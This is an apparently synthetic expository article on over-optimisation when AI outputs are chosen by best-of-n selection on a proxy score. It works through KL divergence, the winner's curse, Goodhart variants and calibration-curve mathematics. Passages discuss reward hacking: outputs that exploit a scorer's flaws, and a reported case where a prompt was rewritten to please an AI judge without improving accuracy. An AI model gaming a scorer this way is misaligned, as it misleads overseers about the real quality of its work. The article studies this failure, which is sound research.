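# Over-optimisation when outputs are selected by a proxy score

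## Choosing an output by a proxy score

Over-optimisation is a failure of AI systems that produce several possible outputs and return the one with the highest internal score. For example, a question-answering system might write sixteen answers and show the user only the one that scores highest. Choosing from more answers usually helps, but past some point the chosen answer can get worse by the standard users care about while its internal score keeps rising. The risk exists wherever outputs are chosen using a score that is only a proxy for what people want, as in much machine translation, code generation and chatbot work.

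The system generates several outputs, called candidates. A selection step then picks one and discards the rest. This step does not train the generating model or change its weights.

### A running case

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) built a system that has every part of this arrangement. They trained GPT-3, a large language model, to search the web through a text interface and write paragraph-length answers with references. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team also collected about 21,500 comparisons, in each of which a person chose the better of two answers to the same question. They used about 16,000 of these to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers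 the higher-scoring answer.

For each question, the system generates 4, 16 or 64 answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. People preferred the top-scoring of 64 answers to a single answer 68% of the time. The same model wrote both, so the whole gain came from generating more answers and selecting among them.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The reward model's number is the proxy score, the internal score used to select a candidate. The human judges' verdict is the evaluation score, which measures the selected candidate afterwards. Actual quality is distinct from both scores and means whether the answer is true, clear and useful to the person who asked.

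WebGPT shows why the last two should be kept separate. Labellers found subtle fabrications hard to spot, so Nakano and colleagues did not directly test their belief that the system made fewer of them than plain GPT-3. They had labellers check claims against the references the model had gathered, which made the judgements easier and more consistent. But they warned that this encourages the model to cherry-pick references that labellers will find convincing. An answer based on one persuasive but unrepresentative web page could score well with both the reward model and the human judge and still mislead the reader.

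In *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of text-generation methods, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) build this layering into their notation. Their scoring function is a proxy for a reward function, which is a proxy for "acceptability", the user's own measure of a good output. They add that there is typically no known way to measure acceptability in practice.

Research papers often call the evaluation score the "true" or "gold" reward, which overstates its accuracy. Human ratings are slow and expensive, so in many experiments the gold reward is the output of another, usually larger, reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for instance, a 70-billion-parameter model supplies all the preferences. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls true reward an idealisation and asks researchers to state what their independent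 evaluation measures. This is sound advice because users may not notice a drop in gold reward, and a rise is weak evidence of improvement if the gold reward shares the proxy's errors.

### Reranking, decoding and system combination

The running example is a case of reranking, an old technique from parsing and speech recognition. One component produces a list of plausible outputs, and another reorders the list using a different, ideally better, score. The scorer may predict which outputs people prefer, but for mathematics or code it is often a verifier, a model or test suite that estimates whether a candidate is correct.

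Decoding, the process of producing a text from a language model's probabilities, also selects outputs by a proxy score, although the selection is less visible. Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished outputs, extends each by every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and retains the most probable extensions. The proxy score is the generating model's probability, and beam search applies it to unfinished outputs at each step instead of once to complete texts. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding starts from complete candidates and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others.

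In system combination, the candidates come from different systems. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab built a coding system, CodeMonkeys, that scored 57.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, when it chose among its own attempted fixes. The lab then applied the same selection method to fixes from several of the benchmark's top entries and scored 66.2%, higher than any of those entries alone. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) treats combining several models' outputs as a special case of MBR decoding, along with majority voting over one model's sampled answers.

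| Method | Where the candidates come from | What supplies the proxy score | What sets the selection budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking with a reward model | Repeated samples from one model | Predicted human preference | Number of candidates |
| Reranking with a verifier | Repeated samples from one model | Tests passed, or estimated chance of being correct | Number of candidates |
| Beam search | Partial outputs, extended token by token | The generating model's own probability | Beam width |
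| MBR decoding | Usually samples from one model | Average similarity to the other candidates | Number of candidates |
| System combination | Outputs of several systems | Votes, similarity or a separate scorer | Number of systems, and of candidates from each |

The selection budget in the last column is the amount of searching done in the step. Engineers increase it in the hope of getting a better output.

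### Best-of-n and its distance from the model

Best-of-n is the plainest selection step, and most of the theory concerns it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, write it out as a short algorithm:

1. Draw n candidates independently from the generating model, all for the same input.
2. Compute the proxy score of each.
3. Return the candidate with the highest proxy score.

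With n = 1 there is no selection. As n grows, the outputs users see differ more from what the model would ordinarily write. The usual measure of this difference is the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability with selection and its probability without, averaged over the selected outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n the calculation is short. Replace each candidate's proxy score by its quantile u, so that u = 0.9 means a score higher than 90% of what the model writes. A single random output is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n falls below a given u only if all n candidates do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's quantile has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) sets it out, is

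KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The factor n inside the logarithm contributes log n. The factor uⁿ⁻¹ contributes n − 1 times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n for the winner. The total is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.91 at n = 1,000.

The divergence grows slowly with n, and OpenAI gives an intuition for why in a post on the mathematics of best-of-n. If a system samples until it hits an output in some chosen set, the divergence is the negative logarithm of that set's probability. Best-of-n does roughly this with the top 1/n of the model's outputs, which have probability 1/n, so the divergence is roughly log n. (The true figure is up to one nat lower, because the winner sometimes falls outside the top 1/n.) Doubling n therefore adds at most 0.69 nats. Going from 30,000 to 60,000 candidates requires 30,000 more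 answers but moves the distribution only about as far as going from 64 to 128. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 candidates per question.

The formula assumes continuous scores, with no ties. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that in general it is only an upper bound on the divergence, although earlier papers had used it as an equality. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, paired with a reward that favours 1. After a few draws, selection returns 1 nearly every time, so further draws change almost nothing. The divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64 and keeps growing. The formula is close to exact for paragraph-length answers, because the model rarely writes the same paragraph twice, but it can be badly off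 for one-word answers.

A small KL divergence does not by itself make best-of-n safe. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which trains the model towards a higher proxy score. Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence both to improve the output and to make it worse, and they concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Within best-of-n, it conveniently measures how far selection has shifted the outputs, but not whether they have improved.

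A small shift in the output distribution can be enough to cause a bad outcome. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a trick of phrasing that the reward model scores above everything else. A single draw returns such an answer 0.1% of the time, best-of-64 about 6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63%. Best-of-n can only return what the model has written, so the generator could always produce the trick. As Wahi points out, the important factors in practice are how rare the exploit is and how many draws the system makes.

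### What a larger budget can do

As n grows, the selected output's average proxy score cannot fall, because adding outputs to a pool never lowers its maximum. Its evaluation score may fall, so researchers plot that score against n to see how it changes.

Nakano and colleagues used an estimator that gets the whole best-of-n curve from one pool of N candidates, without a separate experiment for each n. It ranks the pool by proxy score, from 1 for the worst to N for the best. The candidate at rank i has the highest proxy score in a subset of size n when the other n − 1 members all rank below it. This is true of C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up the candidates' evaluation scores, each weighted by this fraction, gives the expected score of best-of-n for any n up to N.

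The evaluation score may keep rising across the tested range (continued gain). A coding agent in OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* went from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% when a critic model chose among five. The score may also plateau, so that extra candidates cost money without changing the score. It may rise and then fall, as it does for standard best-of-n in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). It may fall immediately, so that choosing between two candidates is worse than taking the first one. Khalaf and colleagues list another possibility, an early decline that later reverses, which they call "reward grokking".

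Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain how accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of candidates, n, grows. They study problems where each answer is either right or wrong. Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. At very large n, the typical answer hardly matters, and the result depends on whether the very highest scores belong to correct or incorrect answers. Accuracy can therefore rise at first and eventually fall if a scorer usually ranks correct answers above incorrect ones but gives its very highest scores to incorrect answers.

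Any label for a measured curve applies only to the range measured. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that no finite pool can certify that a curve keeps rising beyond the pool's size. Five attempts from a coding agent, or even 256 answers to a mathematics problem, cannot establish how the curve would behave over the next thousand.

Over-optimisation is a drop in the evaluation score as the selection budget grows, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues used the word this way and linked it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where the drop begins the hacking threshold. A plateau in the evaluation score is wasteful but isn't over-optimisation, and neither is a proxy score that is merely too high. In Wahi's example, the proxy equals the true reward plus a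 constant, so every candidate's score is too high, but the ranking is perfect and a larger n does no harm. Many papers call the drop "reward hacking". Wahi uses that term more broadly, to include exploits that raise the proxy score without changing the quality of the work.

### How it differs from overfitting

Over-optimisation can look like overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, because both produce a curve that improves and then deteriorates. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a book on learning from human feedback, distinguishes the two. In overfitting, the training and test scores measure the same task on different data, whereas in over-optimisation the two scores measure different things. The system does get better at earning a high proxy score, on new inputs as well as old, but the proxy score doesn't exactly match the goal.

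The difference between over-optimisation and overfitting is even clearer with a selection step, because a single best-of-n call involves no learning. The reward model may well have overfitted its own training comparisons, which is one way for errors to get into a proxy score, but whether those errors do harm depends on n. An overfitted model needs to be retrained or replaced, whereas a team that has set n too high can correct the problem on the next question by drawing fewer candidates, provided it knows that the evaluation score has begun to fall.

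## Inflated winning scores, falling quality and Goodhart's law

For almost any score with random errors, the best-of-n winner's proxy score overstates its quality. It doesn't follow that drawing more candidates makes the winner worse, which happens with only some scores. People who warn about best-of-n often merge these two claims. Khalaf and colleagues, for example, call best-of-n a victim of the "winner's curse" and describe the curse as a true reward that rises and then collapses. Economists use the term for a milder effect, in which quality need not fall.

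### The winner's curse

Three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, first described the winner's curse in 1971. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) retells their example. Several companies bid for the right to drill on land that is worth the same to all of them, and each relies on its own experts' estimate of that value. The estimates are right on average, but some are far too high and others far too low. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner has probably overestimated the value.

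Thaler distinguishes two ways the winning bidder can suffer. The winner may bid more than the land is worth and lose money, or the land may be worth less than the winner's experts thought, which can happen even when the winner makes a profit. Bazerman and Samuelson produced losses in classrooms by auctioning jars of coins and other small objects, with each jar worth $8. The students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

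Only the milder version of the winner's curse, in which the winner is worth less than estimated, applies to best-of-n. An oil company loses money because it pays a price based on its inflated estimate. A system that returns the top-scoring of 64 answers doesn't pay for the answer based on its score, so the answer may be worse than its score suggests and still be better than the one the system would have returned without selection.

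### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the overestimate also occurs without an auction. Suppose one person estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero, the winning estimate is too high on average, because an error that raises an option's estimate also makes that option more likely to be picked.

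*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof in which A is the option with the highest estimate and B is the option with the highest true value.

1. A's estimate minus A's value is at least A's estimate minus B's value, because B's value is at least as high as A's.
2. A's estimate minus B's value is at least B's estimate minus B's value, because A has the highest estimate.
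3. B's estimate minus B's value averages zero, so A's overstatement averages zero or more.

The proof cannot show that searching harder leads to a worse choice, because it compares the winner's estimate with the winner's actual value rather than comparing the winner with the option that a smaller search would have found.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which Ben-Haim reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates of their value have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With ten such options, the highest estimate averages 1.54. The overstatement grows with the number of options, but the choice makes no difference to the value obtained because every option is worth the same.

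A choice can also be good even if its estimate is inflated. Smith and Winkler give an example, with figures corrected in 2007, of three options worth −1, 0 and 1. The highest estimate is 0.54 too high on average, but it belongs to the best option 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick.

### A case in which quality keeps rising

A simple model of best-of-n shows how the two claims differ. Suppose each candidate's quality Q follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer adds an independent error E with the same distribution, so the proxy score is S = Q + E. The evaluation score measures Q exactly.

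The proxy score has variance 2, so the highest of n proxy scores averages √2 times the average maximum of n standard normal draws. That average maximum is 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.24 for n = 1,000. Quality and error have the same distribution and contribute equally to the score, so candidates with score s have an average quality of s/2.

| n | Winner's mean proxy score | Winner's mean quality | Mean overstatement | Mean quality if the scorer made no errors |
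|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As the number of candidates rises from 10 to 1,000, the overstatement and the quality both more than double. Because of the scorer's errors, selection achieves about 71% of the improvement that an error-free scorer would give, at every n.

Even when errors are much larger, the winner's average quality still rises with every additional candidate. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the correlation between proxy score and quality is only 0.32. At n = 1,000 the winner's proxy score averages 10.25 and its quality 1.03, so nine-tenths of the score is error.

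Smith and Winkler propose using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with a prior expectation. In the model above, this halves every score, which removes the overstatement but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the system returns the same candidate. The correction can change the winner when the scorer is less reliable for some candidates than for others, because it then shrinks the less reliable scores more. Ben-Haim objects that the method requires probability distributions, which are often unknown.

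The inflation matters when a team treats the winner's proxy score as a measure of performance. In *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani et al. (2026) criticise this practice in management research, where researchers often use the same model to choose a decision and then evaluate it. This leaves the estimation errors that influenced the choice uncorrected, and the model often predicts a substantial improvement where none exists. A best-of-n system needs a separate evaluation for the same reason.

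### What Goodhart's law originally meant

Researchers often explain falling quality by citing Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, who became Chief Adviser to the Bank of England, formulated it in a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the law's first appearance. Central banks had begun setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. They typically chose the measure of money with the most stable relationship to national income, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had targeted.

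Goodhart concluded that any "observed statistical regularity", such as the link between money and inflation, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The account attributes the collapse to people changing their behaviour once they have an incentive to meet a target. McIntyre (2000) notes that financial institutions can easily invent new types of assets.

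This original statement is weaker than the version now common in AI research. If the link between a measure and a goal collapses, pushing the measure higher may only stop helping. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law. In their strong form, which describes over-optimisation, further optimisation harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, also take the law to predict an eventual decline, but they found one in only 19.3% of their experiments, even though reinforcement learning, unlike selection, changes the system's behaviour.

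### The four variants, applied to selection

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways a proxy can fail under optimisation into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These types behave very differently when the generating model stays fixed and the system only chooses among its outputs.

In the **regressional** variant, choosing a high score also means choosing a high error. This happens in every best-of-n system whose score contains noise, and the normal-distribution model above is a pure case. Noise of that kind makes the improvement from selection smaller but never turns it into a decline. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat because Bayes' rule can correct for it. Bayes' rule does correct the inflated estimate, but recovering the missed gain requires a better scorer.

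A score may track quality well over its ordinary range but fail at extreme values, which is called extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Keeping the generator fixed doesn't prevent this, because it already produces a few strange outputs and sampling with a large n will include them. A reward model's training data may contain almost nothing like them.

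Wahi gives a small example that shows how this can make quality fall. The generator has only five possible outputs:

| Output | How often the model writes it | Quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The proxy ranks the three common outputs correctly but overrates the two rare ones. A single draw has an average quality of 0.31. As the number of candidates, n, increases, the average proxy score keeps rising, but average quality peaks at 0.68 at n = 8, when the system usually finds c but rarely finds d or e. Quality then drops to 0.35 at n = 64. At n = 100 it is 0.29, which is worse than no selection, and it approaches 0.10 as n grows further and e wins nearly every time.

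Across the model's ordinary outputs, this proxy has a correlation of 0.93 with quality. The very noisy scorer in the earlier model had a correlation of 0.32 but never caused quality to decline. A high correlation on ordinary outputs is therefore poor evidence that a scorer is safe to use with a large n, because what the system returns then depends on the 4% of outputs that barely affect the correlation.

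In the **causal** variant of Goodhart's law, a measure fails because someone changes it, or changes one of its causes, without improving the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades can raise the measure of learning without improving the learning itself. Manheim and Garrabrant say this variant requires an intervention, and choosing among finished answers is not an intervention.

Gao and colleagues apply the term more loosely. In their hypothetical example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to favour length. They say that selecting by that reward model would yield longer answers that are no better. This is too pessimistic for selection alone. If some answers are long because they are informative, choosing a long answer still makes an informative one more likely. Length stops being a reliable sign of informativeness when someone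 trains or instructs the model to write at length, since it can then add padding.

Wahi reports a failure in a production system that involved a change to the generator itself. An automated process rewrote the system's prompt so that its output used the vocabulary an AI judge preferred. The share of outputs whose reasoning the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

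In the **adversarial** form, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. Financial institutions that invent assets to escape a monetary target are another example. A fixed generator that has no information about the scorer cannot respond in this way, because it produces the same mix of answers whichever answers score highly. Gao and colleagues did not expect such effects in their experiments because their 2022 models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies. They warned that their results might not extend to more capable models.

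However, answers can be adapted to the scorer before selection. Developers may have trained the generator against a similar reward model, or the prompt may describe how answers will be scored. In a system that combines several models' outputs, a contributor who knows the scorer can tailor answers to it. The candidates then already include answers that exploit the scorer's weaknesses, and a larger n makes it more likely that one of them wins.

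### Does enough optimisation always do harm?

A common argument for expecting quality to decline is invalid as it stands. It assumes that every proxy is imperfect and that optimisation favours outputs that the proxy overrates, and concludes that enough optimisation must do harm.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the candidates, so an imperfect proxy can give every candidate the wrong score and still select the best one. This happens in Wahi's example, where the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, and with any other change that preserves the order. The argument therefore holds only if the proxy misranks some of the outputs that the generator actually writes.

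Subtracting a constant from the proxy scores shows that quality can also decline without inflation, so neither requires the other. In the five-output example, subtracting 1 from every proxy score puts each score below the output's true quality, so the winner's score never overstates its quality. The ranking doesn't change, though, and quality still falls from 0.68 towards 0.10.

Optimisation selects for high quality as well as for large errors, because either can produce a high score. In the normal-distribution model, quality and error contribute equally to each increase in the winner's score. A larger change in the distribution of outputs does not necessarily lead to more error. Wahi considers three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. One change to their probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.28 nats, cuts the overrated output's share from 33% to 15%, while another,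 with a divergence of only 0.013 nats, raises it to 40%.

The argument lacks a premise about the highest-scoring candidates. For quality to fall, higher-scoring candidates must be worse, on average, than lower-scoring ones over some part of the score's range. The selection budget must also be large enough that the winner often comes from that part, and the resulting loss outweighs the benefit of avoiding low-scoring candidates. The five-output example meets these conditions once n exceeds eight. The normal-distribution model never does, because average quality at any given score is half that score.

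Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem supports this more limited conclusion. Although it is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", it shows only that, under certain conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction once. The theorem therefore allows the true reward to improve steadily.

The overrated outputs can be common. In a second version of Wahi's example, the proxy gives its highest score to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of what the model writes. Picking the higher-scoring of just two candidates lowers average quality from 0.31 to 0.18. Goodhart's law describes this failure poorly, because the proxy and quality were negatively correlated from the start and there was no useful regularity to collapse.

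Limiting n limits how much the proxy score and true reward can differ. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors lie within a range of width M, selection can change the average gap between proxy score and true reward by at most M√(KL/2). For best-of-4 this is 0.56M. By n = 20 the bound exceeds M, and since the gap can never change by more than M, the formula is no longer informative. Even at small n, it restricts only the gap between the scores, so quality can still fall.

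## Why the highest proxy scores decide the outcome

We can use the calibration curve, Q(u), to calculate how many candidates a system can draw before drawing more lowers the quality of its output. If all the answers a model might write to a question are ranked by proxy score, Q(u) is the average evaluation score of the answers at quantile u. For example, Q(0.5) is the average for answers in the middle of the ranking, and Q(0.99) is the average for answers with a higher proxy score than 99% of the others. Q never falls if the ranking is perfect, and it is flat if the ranking is unrelated to quality.

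### From the calibration curve to the result

Let V(n) be the winner's average evaluation score in best-of-n. The winner's quantile has density n uⁿ⁻¹, the same density that gave the formula for KL divergence. A winner at quantile u has an average evaluation score of Q(u), because the other candidates are independent draws and reveal nothing more about it. Averaging over the possible quantiles gives

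V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

The number of candidates, n, affects only the weights n uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrate near u = 1 as n grows. For a set of questions, the same formula applies to the average of their calibration curves.

As an example, suppose that every answer is either right or wrong, so that Q is the share of right answers at each quantile:

| Proxy score | Share of all answers | Share that are right |
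|---|---|---|
| Below the 90th percentile | 90% | 0.4 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 9% | 0.9 |
| Above the 99th percentile | 1% | 0.1 |

The best of n falls below the 90th percentile with probability 0.9ⁿ and below the 99th with probability 0.99ⁿ. Weighting each band by the winner's chance of coming from it gives

V(n) = 0.4(0.9ⁿ) + 0.9(0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ) + 0.1(1 − 0.99ⁿ) = 0.1 + 0.8(0.99ⁿ) − 0.5(0.9ⁿ).

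A single answer is right 44% of the time. Accuracy peaks at 69% with 20 candidates. With 100 it is 39%, which is worse than choosing at random, and it approaches 10% as the number of candidates grows further. The 1% of answers with the highest proxy scores barely affect accuracy when the system draws one answer, but nearly every selected answer comes from that 1% once it draws several hundred.

### What one more candidate is worth

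Suppose the system already has n candidates and draws another. The newcomer changes the output only if it outscores the current winner. The expected evaluation score then changes by the sum of all the rises and falls in Q between the old winner's quantile and the new one's. A rise or fall at quantile u counts only if all n existing candidates lie below u, which has probability uⁿ, and the newcomer lies above it, which has probability 1 − u. The value of one more candidate is therefore

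V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at quantile u.

In the example, Q jumps by 0.5 at the 90th percentile and drops by 0.8 at the 99th, so the formula gives 0.05(0.9ⁿ) − 0.008(0.99ⁿ). The second candidate raises accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, and the 21st is the first to lower it.

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1), close to the cutoff for the top 1/n of scores. It is smaller at lower scores because one of the existing candidates has almost certainly scored higher already, and smaller at higher scores because a new candidate rarely scores that high. When a system draws n candidates, the quality of its output therefore depends mainly on how good the top-scoring 1/n of answers are. The selected answer comes from the top 1/n about 63% of the time and from the top 3/n about 95% of the time. At n = 64, it comes from the top 1% nearly half the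 time.

A defect in the proxy has little effect on best-of-n selection if it appears only at scores that n samples rarely reach. Gui and colleagues show that if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ of proxy scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ times the range of the evaluation score. For a defect in the top 0.1% of scores, that limit is 1% of the range at n = 10 and 63% at n = 1,000.

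### Why ranking accuracy can miss the defect

Developers often grade a scorer by its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer has the higher score. In the example, a random right answer outscores a random wrong one 57.5% of the time. If a developer fixes the scorer so that its top 1% of answers are right 90% of the time, like the ones just below them, ranking accuracy rises only to 59.1%, but the accuracy of best-of-100 rises from 39% to 90%. A benchmark built on random pairs would show little difference between the two scorers.

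Khalaf and colleagues deliberately created a defect of this kind. They generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the true reward equal to the proxy score, except among the highest-scoring answers, where the true reward fell as the proxy score rose. As n grew, the true reward of best-of-n first rose and then fell. Even when the defect covered only the top 5% of answers, a tuned, softer selection rule beat best-of-n by 10% from about n = 50.

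Ranking accuracy is still useful. A scorer that is wrong about the answers it scores highest may well be wrong about ordinary ones too, and in Gui and colleagues' tests on real reward models, ranking accuracy predicted the failures about as well as a measure of the top scores did. But a scorer with good ranking accuracy can still be wrong about the 1% of answers it scores highest.

### How many times the result can change direction

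The formula for one more candidate also limits the shape of V(n). Gui and colleagues prove that V(n) has no more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, adding candidates never lowers V(n). If Q rises and then falls, V(n) has a single peak, which may be at n = 1.

The example shows why a single-peaked Q gives a single-peaked V(n). With each additional candidate, the gain from the rise in Q, 0.05(0.9ⁿ), shrinks by 10%, while the loss from the fall, 0.008(0.99ⁿ), shrinks by only 1%. Once the loss is larger than the gain, it stays larger. A system with a calibration curve of this shape can therefore stop as soon as another candidate would not help, because adding more would not give a better result. For curves with more turns, Gui and colleagues adapt Descartes' rule of signs, under which a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes.

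V(n) can also have fewer turning points than Q. If 85% of the answers below the 90th percentile were right, instead of 40%, Q would still rise to 0.9 before dropping to 0.1. But the rise would be too small to offset the drop, so V(n) would fall from the second candidate onwards.

The stopping rule needs care when a team averages over many questions, because the average curve can have several peaks even when each question's curve has only one. This can happen when easy questions peak at one quantile and hard questions at another.

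### Khalaf and colleagues' theorem

In their "inevitability" theorem, Khalaf and colleagues make the stronger claim that V(n) changes direction at most once for any bounded, non-negative true reward, whatever the shape of Q. The theorem is incorrect as printed, because a small change to the example gives a curve with both a peak and a trough.

Keep the three bands, but let the answers above the 99.99th percentile be right 90% of the time. The formula becomes

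V(n) = 0.9 + 0.8(0.99ⁿ) − 0.5(0.9ⁿ) − 0.8(0.9999ⁿ).

| n | 1 | 20 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V(n) | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Accuracy rises, falls to a low of 0.14 at about n = 460, and rises again. The true reward here lies between 0 and 1, and best-of-n meets the theorem's other conditions. The sudden jumps in Q do not cause this pattern, since steep slopes in the same places would give almost the same numbers.

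The mistake is in the appendix, where Khalaf and colleagues misapply a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. They write the slope of V(n) as an average, over the winner's quantile u, of the true reward multiplied by 1/n + log u. This second factor is negative at low quantiles and positive at high ones, so the product changes sign once. Under Karlin's theorem, averaging cannot add sign changes as n varies, but the theorem applies only if the function being averaged is the same for every n. This function contains n, and its sign change moves towards the top of the ranking as n grows.

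The product goes from negative to positive, and Karlin's theorem preserves that order, so the argument also implies that V(n) can only fall and then rise. This would rule out the pattern the theorem is meant to explain, in which quality rises and then falls.

Gui and colleagues' proof avoids the problem because the changes in Q do not depend on n. Khalaf and colleagues' conclusion does hold for best-of-n when Q has at most one turning point.

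The missing condition matters in practice. A corollary by Khalaf and colleagues classifies curves by the slope of the true reward at the very bottom and top of the ranking. If the modified example sloped slightly upwards at both ends, it would count as steady improvement under this corollary, despite the fall from 0.70 to 0.14. HedgeTune, their method for choosing n, searches for a point where V(n) is level, and in this example one such point is the worst possible choice.

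### Which errors make the curve turn down

Whether Q falls near the top depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes. Gui and colleagues analyse proxy scores that equal quality plus an independent error, where quality has an upper and a lower limit. A very high score can then come from high quality or a large error, and which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

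Suppose that half of all answers are right, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. A right answer scores s if its error is s − 1, and a wrong answer scores s if its error is s. The odds that an answer with score s is right are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the probability density of the errors. The table gives the share of answers with score s that are right for three error distributions, each with a scale of 1. The Laplace density falls by a constant factor for each extra unit of error. Student's t-distribution is heavy-tailed, so extreme errors are much more common than under a Gaussian (normal) distribution.

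| Proxy score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With Gaussian errors, an error of s is far less likely than an error of s − 1 when s is large, so a very high score is strong evidence of a right answer, and V(n) keeps rising towards the best possible quality. With Laplace errors, the odds of a right answer stop improving as the score rises, and V(n) levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of a right answer. V(n) eventually returns to the average quality of a random answer, and some finite n is best, which is 11 in this example. The best n would be 5 with one degree of freedom, which gives heavier tails,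 and 22 to 24 with five degrees of freedom.

If the error density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards, then V(n) never falls, whatever the distribution of quality. Gaussian and Laplace densities are both log-concave. Gui and colleagues show that for any error density that is not log-concave, Q falls somewhere for some mix of two quality levels.

Even when drawing more candidates keeps improving the result, the gains can come slowly. If the proxy's errors are Gaussian and answers are either right or wrong, the share of selected answers that are wrong shrinks more slowly than any power of n, the number of candidates. Each further improvement therefore requires multiplying n by an increasingly large factor.

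A very small share of heavy-tailed errors is enough to change the long-run outcome. Suppose one answer in a million receives a heavy-tailed error and the rest receive Gaussian ones. The result of best-of-1,000 differs from the Gaussian-only result by at most 0.1% of the range of quality. With enough candidates, though, nearly all the winners have heavy-tailed errors, and V(n) returns to the average. Results from a finite pool of candidates therefore cannot show that a curve will keep rising.

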